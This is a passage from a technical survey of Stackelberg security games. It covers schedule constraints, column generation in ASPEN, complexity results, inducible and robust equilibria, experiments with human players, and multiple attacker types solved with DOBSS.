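1. Choose an assignment that uses only nonzero entries. It must include every guard and every target whose total equals the probability still to be allocated, because these have to take part in every remaining assignment.
2. Give this assignment as much probability as possible. The limit comes when one of its entries reaches 0 or when another guard or target must take part in everything that remains.
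3. Subtract that probability from the entries and repeat until nothing is left.

| Guard 1 | Guard 2 | Probability | Why it cannot be higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | 0.2 | C needs a guard in all the remaining 0.8 |
| A | C | 0.3 | Guard 1 has no time left at A |
| B | C | 0.3 | Guard 1 has no time left at B |
| C | B | 0.2 | Nothing remains |

Step 1 is always possible. Suppose three guards must take part in every remaining assignment. Together they have three times the remaining probability to place, and no target can take more than the remaining probability, so they have at least three targets to choose from. The same reasoning works for any number of guards, and for targets that need a guard in every remaining assignment. In 2010, Korzhyk and colleagues used the theorem to show that the whole calculation, from linear programs to lottery, takes polynomial time. The defender makes the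 list of assignments once, then uses one random number a day to pick from it.

### Where schedules break the calculation

Korzhyk and colleagues show that a natural linear program can fail for guards who cover whole schedules, such as air marshals. The program has one unknown for each schedule, the probability that some guard takes it, and adds these probabilities to get the coverage of each target.

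Suppose there are six targets in two groups of three, and three guards, each of whom can cover any two targets in the same group. Each group has three possible pairs. If every pair gets probability 0.5, the six pairs use up exactly three guards. Each target belongs to two pairs, so its computed coverage is 1. But covering all three targets in a group takes two guards, so covering both groups takes four. Three guards can cover at most five targets at once, so the highest coverage that the defender can give to all six is 5/6, by covering all of one randomly chosen group and a random pair in the other.

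Another of their examples has two outbound flights, 1 and 2, and two return flights, 3 and 4. One marshal can fly 1 and 3 or 2 and 4, and the other can fly 1 and 4 or 2 and 3. If each marshal takes each tour half the time, the computed coverage of every flight is again 1. But any tour by one marshal shares a flight with any tour by the other, so together they never cover more than three of the four flights.

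These errors can affect practical software such as ERASER-C, the extension of ERASER for guards of several types, which works with coverage probabilities in this way. Jain, Kardeş and colleagues tested it in *Security Games with Arbitrary Schedules* on five flights and three marshals. The tours are flights 1 and 2, 2 and 3, 3 and 4, 4 and 5, and 5 and 1, and no flight may have more than one marshal. ERASER-C returns a coverage of 1 for every flight, which would be worth 1 to the defender. But at most two marshals can fly each day without sharing a flight, so they cover four of the five flights and the best coverage is 0.8. An attack then gives the defender −0.2. ERASER-C was reliable for the international flights in IRIS, where each schedule had one departure and one return, but not for longer domestic tours.

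### Which cases have fast algorithms

A game may still be easy to solve by another method when the natural program fails. Korzhyk and colleagues settled which cases have a polynomial-time algorithm, one whose running time grows no faster than some power of the size of the game. They assume that a guard who can cover a schedule can also cover any part of it. In the middle case, the targets fall into two groups and each schedule includes at most one from each, such as a departure and a return.

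| | Schedules of one target | Two targets, one from each group | Any two targets | Three or more targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interchangeable guards | Polynomial | Polynomial | Polynomial | NP-hard |
| Guards with different abilities | Polynomial | NP-hard | NP-hard | NP-hard |

The game with six targets has interchangeable guards and falls in the "any two targets" column, so a polynomial-time algorithm can solve it even though the natural program gives the wrong answer. The game with two marshals and four flights belongs to a class that is NP-hard to solve.

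All the hardness results hold even if one side's gain is the other's loss. The proof for schedules of three targets starts from the known hard problem of deciding whether some of the triples in a given list cover every object exactly once. Each object becomes a target and each triple a schedule, and there are a third as many guards as targets. The defender gets 1 if the attacked target has a guard and 0 if not. The defender can guarantee 1 only by covering every target every day, which is possible only if some of the triples cover every object exactly once. A fast algorithm for every such game would therefore also solve that problem quickly.

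### Why indifference is no longer enough

The indifference equation still gives the coverage each target needs to hold the attacker to an expected utility of u. In the simple game, the defender could implement these coverages if they added up to at most m. With schedules, the total is not enough to determine whether the defender can implement them.

Suppose the single guard in the four-target game can visit both A and C in one day, or both B and D, and may skip either stop. At u = 3, the required coverages are 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and 0. They now take up only 80% of the guard's days, because the guard can visit C on days spent at A. The defender can therefore lower u to 2, where the required coverages are 0.6, 0.4, 0.4 and 0. The guard goes to A on 60% of days, stopping at C on two thirds of those, and to B on the other 40%. The attacker strikes C, and the defender gets 0 instead of −1.

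A, B and C are still equally attractive to the attacker, but the condition that determines u has changed from c_A + c_B + c_C = 1 to c_A + c_B = 1. The right condition depends on the schedules and is hard to guess when many of them overlap.

If guards may always skip stops, the proof that no other strategy does better still works, with "implementable" in place of "adds up to at most m". The defender looks for the lowest u at which the required coverages are implementable. If guards must complete their tours, even this rule fails. In the same example, C would then get the same coverage as A, and D the same as B. The best the defender can do is to send the guard to A and C 60% of the time. That makes A and B worth 2 to the attacker but C only 1, so the attacker strikes B and the defender gets −2. The defender would gladly remove a third of C's coverage, which would bring the attacker back to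 C, but can't do so without also removing guard time from A. (The same rigidity can undermine the strong tie-breaking rule, as the next section explains.)

### Generating assignments as they are needed

One remedy is to go back to the general linear programs, which have a variable for each complete assignment, so that any solution is a probability distribution over assignments the guards can carry out. The difficulty is that the number of assignments can be very large. Jain and colleagues give an example with 100 flights, tours of three flights and 10 marshals, where there can be up to 100,000 tours and each assignment is a choice of 10 of them.

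Column generation avoids listing them all. It solves the program with a few assignments, looks for a missing one that would improve the result, adds it, and solves again. To find it, the method uses the solver's values for relaxing each constraint. In the program for a target t*, the score of an assignment is the sum of

- the defender's payoff if the attacker strikes t* under this assignment, and
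- for every other target t, the value of relaxing its constraint, times the difference between the attacker's payoffs from striking t* and from striking t.

If a missing assignment has a higher score than the program's current result, adding it can improve that result. If none does, the current lottery is optimal for t*.

In the example where the guard may skip stops, the program for target C starts with two assignments, A alone and B alone. C has no coverage, so the defender gets −2. No constraint binds, so an assignment's score is the defender's payoff from an attack on C, which is 3 if the guard visits C. The method adds the tour of A and C. The new solution uses A alone with probability 0.2, A and C with 0.4, and B alone with 0.4, and the defender gets 0. The constraints for A and B now bind, and relaxing either would raise the defender's payoff by 0.5 per unit. An assignment's score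 is now −5, plus 5 if it includes A and 5 if it includes B. No tour includes both, so no score exceeds 0, and the calculation stops after using three of the seven possible assignments.

Lin and colleagues use the same score in their 2026 work on intrusion detection, where an assignment is a configuration of the defender's system. One search routine performs this task and several others, such as finding the best deviation from a proposed Nash equilibrium, using a different score for each.

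### ASPEN

Jain and colleagues built column generation into ASPEN, their program for air marshals. To find the best new assignment, ASPEN represents each tour as a path through a network from a source to a sink, with a link for each flight on the tour. One unit of flow along a path means that one marshal flies that tour. Each link has a weight based on the flight's effect on the score, and an added constraint limits the total flow over all links for the same flight to at most 1. The flow with the lowest total weight gives the best new assignment.

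ASPEN also avoids solving a program for every target. It first uses a version of ORIGAMI to solve a relaxed game in which coverage can go to any target regardless of tours. Removing the tour constraints cannot hurt the defender, so each target's payoff in the relaxed game is an upper bound on what the defender can get from an attack there. As with side constraints, ASPEN doesn't need to solve a program for a target outside the relaxed attack set.

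In the example with tours A and C or B and D, the guard makes at most two stops, so a simple relaxation allows a total coverage of 2. The defender's payoffs in the relaxed game, which are upper bounds, are about −1.33 at A, −0.78 at B, 1.22 at C and −0.78 at D. C has the highest bound, so the search solves its program first and gets 0. No other target can give more than −0.78, so the search ends after one of the four programs. ASPEN's relaxation adds a limit based on one flight from each tour, which can make the bounds tighter.

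In tests with 200 flights, 1,000 tours of five flights and 10 marshals, ASPEN generated an average of 941 assignments out of up to 2.6 × 10^23 possible ones. With 600 tours of two flights each, it generated 126 on average, whereas a version with generic bounds generated 1,532 before finishing or reaching the 30-minute limit. *GUARD* (2025) generates test games for comparing such methods. It places guards at home bases on a map and lists the sets of targets that each can reach in the time available.

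### Solving the game and finding the best single assignment

Column generation reduces the game to a series of simpler problems. In each one, every target has a weight, and the defender looks for the single assignment that covers the greatest total weight. Xu (2016), in *The Mysteries of Security Games*, proved that for any fixed set of possible assignments, the game can be solved in polynomial time exactly when this weighted problem can.

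This explains much of the complexity table. If each guard covers one target, the best assignment covers the m heaviest targets or, if the guards have different abilities, uses the heaviest matching of guards to targets. If interchangeable guards cover two targets each, a variant of matching still works. With three targets per guard, the problem is NP-hard because it includes the puzzle about triples. Xu classifies other applications in the same way. Scheduling Coast Guard boats that move between points on a grid of places and times is a flow problem, which is easy, while screening airline passengers with teams of machines is a packing problem, which is NP-hard.

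A fast way to solve games would also find the best single assignment, though this is less obvious. Xu's proof turns a coverage vector into a game. For each target with positive coverage x, the defender gets 1/x for stopping an attack and 0 for failing. For a target with no coverage, the defender gets 2 for stopping an attack and 1 for failing. The attacker's payoffs are the negatives of the defender's. If guards may skip targets, the defender can guarantee at least 1 in this game exactly when the vector is implementable. For the six targets with a computed coverage of 1, the defender gets 1 or 0 and can guarantee only 5/6, so the vector is not implementable. For a coverage of 5/6 everywhere, the payoff for a successful defence is 6/5 and the guarantee is 5/6 × 6/5 = 1, so the vector is implementable. A method for solving all such games could therefore test any coverage vector. A classical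 result in optimisation turns such a test into a method for finding the best assignment.

The theorem is about games with arbitrary payoffs, so a game with particular payoffs can still be easy to solve. Suppose the targets are the links between every pair of n posts, a guard at a post covers all its links, and all the targets have the same payoffs. Finding the best assignment for arbitrary weights is NP-hard, but because of the symmetry, choosing posts at random is optimal for the defender.

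Xu considers only weights of 0 or more, but in the program for a target t*, the weight on t* can be negative, because more coverage there may drive the attacker away. This doesn't matter if guards can skip t*, since the defender can set the weight to 0 and then drop t* from the assignment. If guards must complete whole tours, the search has to handle the negative weight directly, which may be harder.

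### Exact descriptions of the feasible coverages

The natural program for the six-target game fails because its constraints allow coverages that no mix of guard assignments can implement. Bustamante-Faúndez and colleagues add constraints to such programs until only implementable coverages remain, and call the result a perfect formulation. Every solution to it is a weighted average of at most n + 1 guard assignments.

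For guards who cover one or two targets each, the missing constraints come from a 1965 result by Jack Edmonds on matchings. In any group of n targets, where n is odd and at least 3, the probabilities of the pairs inside the group must add up to at most (n − 1)/2. For a group of three, the limit is 1. In the six-target game, each group's three pairs have a total probability of 1.5, so the new constraint rules this solution out. Under the constraint, two guards can cover pairs and the third covers a single target. The total coverage is then 2 + 2 + 1 = 5, or 5/6 for each target.

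The number of odd groups grows exponentially with the number of targets, so the program starts without these constraints. After each solution, a fast algorithm looks for a group that breaks its limit. If it finds one, the solver adds that group's constraint and runs again.

To recover the lottery, Bustamante-Faúndez and colleagues use column generation with a different aim, which is to minimise the gap between the average coverage of a set of assignments and the computed coverage. The method starts with a few assignments and adds more until the gap is 0. It can also test whether a lottery exists for any given coverage vector, because a gap that stays above 0 means that none does. The same approach solves a game in which the defender protects a network of roads that keeps every town connected, and the attacker strikes one road.

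NP-hard cases are unlikely to have a description of this kind that computers can use efficiently. Bustamante-Faúndez, Bucarey and colleagues (2024), in *Branch-and-price with novel cuts, and a new Stackelberg Security Game*, study targets that cost different amounts to guard, under a fixed budget. Suppose two targets cost 2 each and the budget is 3. Covering both with probability 0.75 costs 3 on average, but the defender can afford only one target on any day, so equal coverage can be at most 0.5 each. The paper's method generates whole assignments, as ASPEN does, with tighter constraints that greatly reduce the search.

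Another option for very large games is to accept an approximate answer. Sinha, Schlenker and colleagues (2017), in *Practical Scalability for Stackelberg Security Games*, proved that the air marshal problem is hard even to approximate well in the worst case, but typical cases were much easier in their tests. Their method solves the natural program, draws an assignment from its probabilities as if they were implementable, and then repairs conflicts such as two marshals on the same flight. It handled up to 3,500 flights, about the number of international flights that leave the United States each day, and left the defender less than 5% worse off than the exact solution. These results are for games in which the attacker's gain equals the defender's loss. In other games, a small error in coverage can send the attacker to a different target, and the defender can lose far more.

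## Making the attacker choose the intended target

In the four-target game, A, B and C are all worth 3 to the attacker. The defender gets −1 only if the attacker chooses C; an attack on A would give the defender −4. The strong tie-breaking rule assumes the attacker chooses C.

*Stackelberg Games with a Robust Leader* (2026) accepts this assumption for a single follower, who loses nothing by choosing what the leader prefers. When several followers play a game among themselves, they may all prefer another equilibrium to the leader's favourite, so the leader in that paper plans for the equilibrium that is worst for it. Attackers won't choose a target to help the defender either, so the defender needs another way to induce the attack on C.

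### Removing a little coverage

The usual remedy is to break the tie by covering the intended target slightly less. If the defender cuts C's coverage from 0.20 to 0.19, an attack on C is worth 3.05 to the attacker, while attacks on A and B are still worth 3. The attacker therefore chooses C, and the defender gets −1.05. With a coverage of 0.199, the defender gets −1.005. The defender can get arbitrarily close to −1 this way, but at exactly 0.20 the attacker is indifferent again.

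The defender can also split the freed 0.01 of guard time between A and B. The attacker's expected payoff from each then drops to 2.95, which doubles the margin in favour of C to 0.1 without taking any more guard time from C.

### When there is no coverage to remove

Suppose D were worth exactly 3 to the attacker without a guard. Coverages of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 would still solve the game, and D would join the attack set with no coverage. Suppose also that an attack on an unguarded D gave the defender −0.5 instead of −1. The strong rule then has the attacker strike D, and the calculation reports −0.5. But the defender cannot make D strictly the best target. D has no coverage to remove, and lowering A, B and C below 3 would take more than one guard. The most the defender can approach is −1, by cutting C's coverage as before. (With D's original payoff of −1 nothing would be lost, since C is just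 as good.)

*On the Inducibility of Stackelberg Equilibrium for Security Games* (Guo, Gan and colleagues, 2018) gives conditions under which the defender can approach the value that the strong rule predicts. Guards must be free to skip any stop on a schedule, and the intended target must have some coverage. The proof uses the remedy itself, in which the defender takes a little coverage off the intended target and changes nothing else. In the modified game, C meets both conditions as the intended target, but D fails the second because it has no coverage.

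A target is inducible if some defender strategy makes it the attacker's only best choice. In the simple game, the defender can test this by leaving the target unguarded and solving the game for the remaining targets. The target is inducible if its uncovered payoff is higher than the attacker's level in that smaller game. Without C, the level is 2, and C can give the attacker up to 2 more than any other target. Without D, the level is 3, so the original D, worth 1, is not inducible, and a D worth exactly 3 would only tie.

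The failure occurs only when D is worth exactly 3. If D were worth 2.99, it would be outside the attack set. If it were worth 3.01, the defender could leave it unguarded and hold the others at 3, which would make D the attacker's best target by 0.01.

### Schedules that tie targets together

The remedy can also fail when guards must complete whole schedules, as Guo and colleagues show in an example with four targets and one guard. The payoffs and schedules below reproduce their results.

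| Target | Attacker, uncovered | Attacker, covered | Defender, uncovered | Defender, covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| 2 | 5 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| 3 | 6 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| 4 | 6 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

The guard can cover targets 1 and 2 together, target 3 alone, target 4 alone, or targets 2, 3 and 4 together. In the strong equilibrium, the guard uses each of the first three schedules a third of the time. Every target is then covered with probability 1/3 and is worth 4 to the attacker. Under the strong rule the attacker strikes target 2, and the defender gets −1/3.

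No small change to the strategy makes target 2 the attacker's strictly best choice. If the guard spends less time on targets 1 and 2, both become more attractive, but target 1 does so twice as fast. If the guard spends more time there, target 3 or 4 loses coverage and becomes the best target. Using the fourth schedule more only adds coverage to target 2. With strategies close to this one, the defender can at best induce an attack on one of the other targets, which gives the defender −2/3.

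The defender does better if the guard spends half the time on targets 1 and 2 and the other half on targets 2, 3 and 4. Target 2 then always has a guard, and the other three are worth 3 each to the attacker. Moving a little time from the first schedule to the second makes target 1 strictly the best for the attacker, and the defender gets almost −1/2.

The problem can also arise when targets have different payoffs. In another of Guo and colleagues' examples, the attacker's uncovered payoffs at four targets are 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the covered payoffs are −1, −2, −3 and −8. One guard covers either the first three targets or the fourth. The attacker's expected payoff at target 2 is always the average of those at targets 1 and 3, so target 2 can tie with them but never beat both. The defender gets 100 for stopping an attack on target 2 and 0 for failing to stop one. The strong equilibrium splits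 the guard's time evenly, which ties the first three targets, and assumes the attacker chooses target 2, for an expected defender payoff of 50. But shifting the guard's time slightly to break the tie can only steer the attacker to target 1 or 3, where the defender gets 0. The best strategy that does not rely on the attacker breaking ties in the defender's favor covers the first three targets 9/14 of the time and steers the attacker to the fourth, which gives the defender about 8.8.

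Guo and colleagues point out that such errors can lead an agency to overestimate what its guards achieve and hire too few of them. The errors can also bias comparisons with handmade schedules in favour of the computed one.

### The inducible Stackelberg equilibrium

Guo and colleagues define the utility guarantee of a strategy as the highest payoff the defender can approach by playing strategies ever closer to it when the attacker breaks ties against the defender. An inducible Stackelberg equilibrium is a strategy with the highest utility guarantee. Unlike a weak equilibrium, it always exists. In the game with four schedules, the utility guarantee is −2/3 for the strong equilibrium and −1/2 for the inducible one.

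The guarantee is easy to find because of inducible targets. Suppose target t is in the attack set under a strategy x, and some other strategy x′ makes t the only best choice. If the defender plays x most of the time and x′ now and then, t becomes strictly the best, however rarely the defender uses x′. The guarantee of x is therefore the defender's highest payoff among the inducible targets in its attack set. The computation has three steps:

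1. For each target, solve a linear program for the largest margin by which it can beat every other target. It is inducible if the margin is above 0.
2. For each inducible target, solve the usual linear program for the best strategy under which that target is a best response.
3. Use the best of these strategies.

In the game with four schedules, targets 1, 3 and 4 are inducible, and the program for each gives −1/2. The method differs from the one in the earlier section on linear programs only because the defender discards targets such as target 2.

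If two targets have the same attacker payoffs and are always covered by the same schedules, the attacker is indifferent between them under every defender strategy, so the defender cannot make either one the attacker's unique best response. Guo and colleagues treat such targets as one and count the worse of the defender's payoffs.

In their tests on games with up to 400 targets, finding this equilibrium took almost the same time as finding a strong one. They also measured how often the strong equilibrium is misleading. The table gives the ranges over ten settings with 400 to 800 targets and three or five guards, using 50 random games per setting.

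| Fault of the strong equilibrium | Share of games |
|---|---|
| It promises more than its guarantee | 18% to 38% |
| Another strategy has a higher guarantee | 4% to 14% |

In most of the games where the promised value was too high, then, the strategy itself was still the best available.

### Why exact ties are rare

Von Stengel and Zamir (2004), in *Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies*, had already shown that the leader's possible equilibrium payoffs form an interval. The upper end is the highest payoff the leader can get if the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour, and the lower end is the highest payoff the leader can approach if the follower breaks ties against the leader. In generic games the interval is a single point, meaning that this holds with probability one when payoffs are drawn at random, and exceptions need an exact coincidence in the payoffs.

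The result by Bulinski and colleagues seems to suggest the opposite. They call a strong equilibrium unstable if it relies on a tie that the follower could break to the leader's disadvantage. A best commitment that is a lottery almost always relies on such a tie. If the follower's payoffs are random too, a best commitment to a fixed action is almost always stable.

The two results are compatible because Von Stengel and Zamir compare the payoffs that the leader can get or approach, while Bulinski and colleagues examine what can happen at one exact strategy. The two-action game from the earlier sections illustrates both. As Conitzer and Korzhyk point out, a leader who plays a with probability 0.49 gets 2.49 without creating a tie, and 0.499 is better still. The leader can thus approach 2.5 however the follower breaks ties. At exactly 0.5, though, the follower may answer "left", which lowers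 the leader's payoff to 0.5.

Bulinski and colleagues also bound the chance that such a drop is small. If the leader's payoffs are random numbers between −W and W, the probability of a mixed optimum with a drop of at most d is at most a constant times d/W, where the constant depends only on how many actions the players have. This implies that drops are not usually negligible when payoffs vary widely, but not that the typical drop is large.

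### Do these theorems cover security games?

Both theorems are about arbitrary payoff matrices. In the four-target game, each player's matrix has 16 entries, one for each pair of guard post and target, but only eight numbers determine them. For example, an attack on C gives the defender −2 whether the guard is at A, B or D. A random matrix has such repetitions with probability zero, so a result that holds for almost every matrix could fail for every security game.

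The agreement between the optimistic and pessimistic values does carry over. If both of the attacker's payoffs at a target rise by k, the attacker's expected payoff there rises by k under every coverage vector, and so does the largest margin by which the target can beat the others. That margin is therefore 0 for only one value of k. If the attacker's payoffs come from a continuous distribution, then with probability one every target is either inducible or never a best response, so the defender can approach the strong value. This argument works for any schedules.

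Guo and colleagues' experiments used whole-number payoffs from −5 to 5, which makes exact coincidences common. With continuous payoffs, the defender's predicted payoff in the strong equilibrium would almost never have exceeded the payoff her strategy guarantees. Real payoffs may be closer to the whole numbers, since experts often rate targets on a short scale. In practice, a target that the defender can make only 0.001 better for the attacker than the others is hardly easier to induce than one she can only make equally good.

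In the simple game, the coverage given by the indifference equation doesn't depend on the sizes of the defender's payoffs. But if those payoffs are random, two targets in the attack set will almost never give the defender exactly the same payoff, so a solution with two or more targets in the attack set is unstable. Zero-sum games are an exception, as Bulinski and colleagues note, because replies that are equally good for the attacker are equally bad for the defender.

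But a security game can also have a mixed optimum that is stable under small changes to the payoffs. In the earlier game with targets X, Y and Z and two guards, suppose that a guarded attack on X now gives the defender 0 instead of −4. One guard stays at X, which is still worth 5 to the attacker. If the other guard spends 4/7 of the time at Y and 3/7 at Z, each of those targets is worth about 3.43 to the attacker. The attacker strictly prefers X, and the defender gets 0, the best possible payoff. The second guard still has to randomise, because the attacker would strike Y or Z if it never had a guard.

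In a security game, the second guard's position makes no difference to an attack on X. In a random payoff matrix, the defender's payoff from that attack would depend slightly on that position, so the defender would gain by shifting the second guard's time until the attacker was about to switch targets.

### Attackers who accept nearly the best target

With C's coverage at 0.19, the attacker gains only 0.05 by choosing C over A, in a game where payoffs range from −4 to 8. An attacker who has estimated the guard frequencies from a few weeks of watching could easily miss so small a difference, and an attack on A would leave the defender almost 3 worse off than an attack on C.

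*Robust Stackelberg Equilibria* (Gan, Han and colleagues, 2023) covers followers who may not choose their best action. It assumes that the follower may choose any action whose payoff is less than δ below the best one, and that the leader commits to the strategy with the best worst-case outcome over those actions. The follower may miss the best action for any reason, such as poor observation, a mistake in reasoning, or payoffs that differ a little from the leader's estimates.

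In the four-target game, for δ up to 2, the defender does best by making C exactly δ better for the attacker than A or B.

| δ | Coverage of A, B, C, D | Attacker's payoff from A, B, C | Defender's worst payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.505, 0.305, 0.19, 0 | 2.95, 2.95, 3.05 | −1.05 |
| 1 | 0.55, 0.35, 0.1, 0 | 2.5, 2.5, 3.5 | −1.5 |
| 2 | 0.6, 0.4, 0, 0 | 2, 2, 4 | −2 |

The equilibrium coverage of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 would give a worst payoff of −4 for every δ in the table. A defender who plans for every possible attack, including irrational ones, can guarantee only about −2.36, by covering A and B with probabilities of about 0.64 and 0.36. With δ = 1, the robust strategy has a higher worst payoff than either.

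Gan and colleagues prove that the leader loses little by protecting against small errors if it can make every follower action the best one by a clear margin. They call the largest such margin the inducibility gap, Δ. Leaving aside D, which no strategy can make a best response, the gap in the four-target game is 2, because C's largest margin over the other targets is 2 and those of A and B are larger. The proof mixes the strong equilibrium, with weight 1 − δ/Δ, and a strategy that makes the intended action best by Δ, with weight δ/Δ. With δ = 1, this is an equal mix of (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and (0.6, 0.4, 0), which gives the coverages in the middle row of the table. When all payoffs lie between 0 and 1, the leader loses at most δ/Δ.

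The definition excludes actions worth exactly δ less than the best one. If A and B still counted as tempting at 2.5 when C is worth 3.5, the defender would have to lower their values slightly further, and no best strategy would exist, for the same reason that a weak equilibrium may not exist.

Gan and colleagues prove that, for arbitrary payoff matrices, computing even a close approximation of a robust equilibrium is NP-hard. Their exact method may have to solve a linear program for each possible set of near-best replies, and the number of these sets doubles with every extra follower action. In one of their games, both the strong equilibrium and the strategy that assumes the worst reply fall short of the robust equilibrium by at least a quarter of the payoff range, so neither of these simpler strategies is a safe substitute.

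The simple security game is much easier because the search is over two numbers instead of sets of targets. The defender guesses the attacker's best payoff, v, and the payoff P to be guaranteed to the defender. A target is harmless if it is worth at most v − δ to the attacker, or if an attack there gives the defender at least P. Each condition sets a minimum coverage, and the defender needs only the smaller of the two, as long as no target is worth more than v to the attacker and one harmless target is worth exactly v. The defender then adds up the coverages and compares the total with m, as in the indifference method. With v = 3.5, P = −1.5 and δ = 1, the coverages add up to exactly one guard.

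### Experiments with human players

Pita, Jain and colleagues (2010), in *Robust solutions to Stackelberg games*, tested such ideas on people. Their program, COBRA, also maximises the defender's worst payoff over the attacker's near-best replies. It can also allow for anchoring, the tendency to assume that all possibilities are equally likely until evidence slowly changes one's mind. To do this, it models the attacker as perceiving a weighted average of the real lottery and one that gives every guard assignment the same probability.

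Students at the University of Southern California played a game modelled on the eight terminals at Los Angeles airport. Three pirates guarded eight doors, and the player chose one door to open. The screen showed both sides' payoffs at every door. Players saw the pirates' positions for 0, 5 or 20 rounds, or saw the exact probability of a guard at each door. They started with $8 and won or lost 15 cents per point. 218 people played 2,960 games, with 40 players for each combination of payoffs, strategy and amount of observation.

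The researchers compared several versions of COBRA with an even split of coverage, with the strategy that assumes the worst reply, and with the strong equilibrium, computed by the program that scheduled patrols at the airport. When players saw the exact probabilities on the screen, the equilibrium strategy gave the defender an average of −2.19 with the first of four payoff sets, while one version of COBRA gave −0.33. That version protected against any reply within 2.5 points of the best. It also gave a weight of 0.37 to an even distribution in modeling how players perceived the probabilities, even though they could see the true ones.

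These payoffs favoured the robust method by design. The researchers chose three of the four payoff sets so that small departures from the attacker's best reply would hurt the defender. The first set was the most extreme, with a worst outcome of −4.56. The fourth was zero-sum, so a near-best reply could only help the defender. Protecting against such replies made no difference there, and COBRA gained only from allowing for anchoring.

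In the third set, where departures did less harm than in the first two, the equilibrium coverage did significantly better than every strategy it was compared with when players saw the exact probabilities. The researchers later experimented further with the anchoring weight and found a setting of COBRA that beat the equilibrium coverage. In the first two sets combined, the version of COBRA with a fixed anchoring weight significantly outperformed all other strategies whenever players had any information about the guards.

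Yang, Kiekintveld and colleagues (2013), in *Improving resource allocation strategies against human adversaries in security games*, modelled the attacker's errors directly instead of guarding against the worst one. In their main model, quantal response, the attacker chooses each target with a probability proportional to e^(λU), where U is the attacker's expected payoff from the target and λ measures how precisely the attacker chooses. At λ = 0 the attacker picks at random, and as λ grows the choice approaches a best response. When λ is positive, the attacker chooses targets with lower expected payoffs less often.

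In the four-target game with λ = 1, under the equilibrium coverage, the attacker chooses A, B and C about 32% of the time each, and the defender's payoff is about −2.6. The robust coverage for δ = 1 gives C somewhat less protection, which raises its share of attacks to 55%. This reduces attacks on A and B and raises the defender's payoff to about −2.1.

Yang and colleagues ran a similar game online, with eight gates and three guards, and displayed the probability of a guard at each gate. The strategy based on quantal response gave the defender a significantly higher payoff than COBRA. They also tried prospect theory, in which people overweight small probabilities and feel losses more strongly than gains. Another model they tried was a variant of quantal response in which the attacker is especially drawn to the least guarded target. This variant was significantly better than the standard version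 in some games.

Such models need data to set λ, and finding the defender's best strategy against them is no longer a linear problem, so Yang and colleagues used a local search from many random starting points. In *A Robust Approach to Addressing Human Adversaries in Security Games*, Pita, John and colleagues acknowledge quantal response as the leading approach in experiments but argue for robustness over a detailed model of the attacker. Researchers can estimate such a model from hundreds of choices made by players in a laboratory, but an airport may have no past attacks to estimate it from.

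## Several attackers, several attacks and unknown payoffs

An airport may have to prepare for a smuggler, a thief and a terrorist at once, each of whom values the terminals differently. An attacker may also strike two places on the same day, or have payoffs that the defender can only guess. In each case the indifference equation still holds, but the quick method for finding the attacker's utility level may not work.

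### Several types of attacker

Suppose the four-target game has two equally likely types of attacker. Type 1 has the payoffs used so far. Type 2 cares mostly about A and somewhat about D.

| Target | Type 2, uncovered | Type 2, covered |
|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | −1 |
| B | 0 | −1 |
| C | 0 | −1 |
| D | 3 | −1 |

The defender's payoffs don't depend on who attacks. The defender must choose one coverage vector for both types and wants the best average payoff.

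| Plan | Coverage of A, B, C, D | Type 1 strikes | Type 2 strikes | Defender's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best against type 1 alone | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2, 0 | C | A | −2.5 |
| Best against type 2 alone | 0.71, 0, 0, 0.29 | B | D | −3.21 |
| Best against both | 0.6, 0.27, 0.13, 0 | C | D | −1.17 |

Under the best plan, type 1's level is about 3.33 and type 2's is 3. At these levels, type 1 requires a coverage of 0.47 at A and type 2 requires 0.6, so A gets 0.6. In general, some best coverage vector gives each target the largest coverage that any type requires there. If a type strikes a target, the coverage there is exactly what that type requires, and no other type can require more. Under the strong tie-breaking rule, the defender can remove any excess coverage from a target that nobody strikes without losing anything.

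With K types, the defender therefore has to find only K levels. With one type, the lowest level was always best, but with several, lowering one type's level can raise another's. In the example, lowering type 1's level to 3 raises type 2's from 3 to 4, and type 2 switches from D to A. The best compromise depends on the defender's payoffs and on which targets the types attack.

The linear programs from the earlier section still work if the defender solves one for each combination of targets, such as type 1 striking C and type 2 striking D. The example has 16 combinations. In general, n targets and K types give n^K combinations, so 10 targets and 5 types give 100,000.

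### DOBSS

*Playing Games for Security* (Paruchuri, Pearce and colleagues, 2008) avoids listing the combinations by using DOBSS (Decomposed Optimal Bayesian Stackelberg Solver), a single mixed-integer program with one yes/no variable for each pair of a type and a target. With 10 targets and 5 types, it needs 50 of these variables. Each type also has its own level, and its constraints are the same as ERASER's for a single attacker, including the large constant. The defender uses one lottery over guard assignments against all the types, and the program maximises the defender's payoff averaged over them. DOBSS is the core of ARMOR, the scheduling system at Los Angeles airport.

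The method gives the right answer because the types act independently. Each type picks its best target regardless of what the others do, so a combination of targets is a best response for all types exactly when each type's target is its own best response. The earlier exact method instead merged the types into one attacker whose actions were combinations of targets. With 10 targets and 5 types, this means solving 100,000 linear programs with 100,000 constraints each.

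With DOBSS, the solver still has to examine exponentially many combinations in the worst case, but its bounds usually let it discard large groups of them. Paruchuri and colleagues tested DOBSS on a game in which a robot patrols two houses at a time and a robber picks one house. With three houses, the older method could handle no more than 7 types of robber in half an hour, while DOBSS solved games with 14 types in under 10 seconds. With four houses, DOBSS took up to 400 seconds to solve games with 14 types.

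### Why the exponential growth is hard to avoid

*Catcher-Evader Games* (Li, Conitzer and Korzhyk, 2016) proved that finding the best commitment against several attacker types is NP-hard even if each type makes one attack and every guard can cover any one target. The proof turns satisfiability, a logic puzzle, into a security game. The puzzle has v variables, each true or false, and w clauses. Each clause lists variables or their negations, at least one of which must be true.

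Each variable becomes two targets, one for the variable and one for its negation. The defender has v guards, and a permanent guard at a target marks that statement as false. An attack on any of these targets is worth 0 to the defender. There is also a bonus target, where an attack is worth 1 to the defender, and a punishment target, where an attack is a disaster. The 3v + w attacker types are equally likely:

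- 2v types each watch one statement. Such a type strikes the bonus target only if its statement has a permanent guard.
- v types each watch a variable and its negation. Such a type strikes the punishment target if both have any coverage.
- w types each watch the statements in one clause. Such a type strikes the punishment target if all of them have any coverage.

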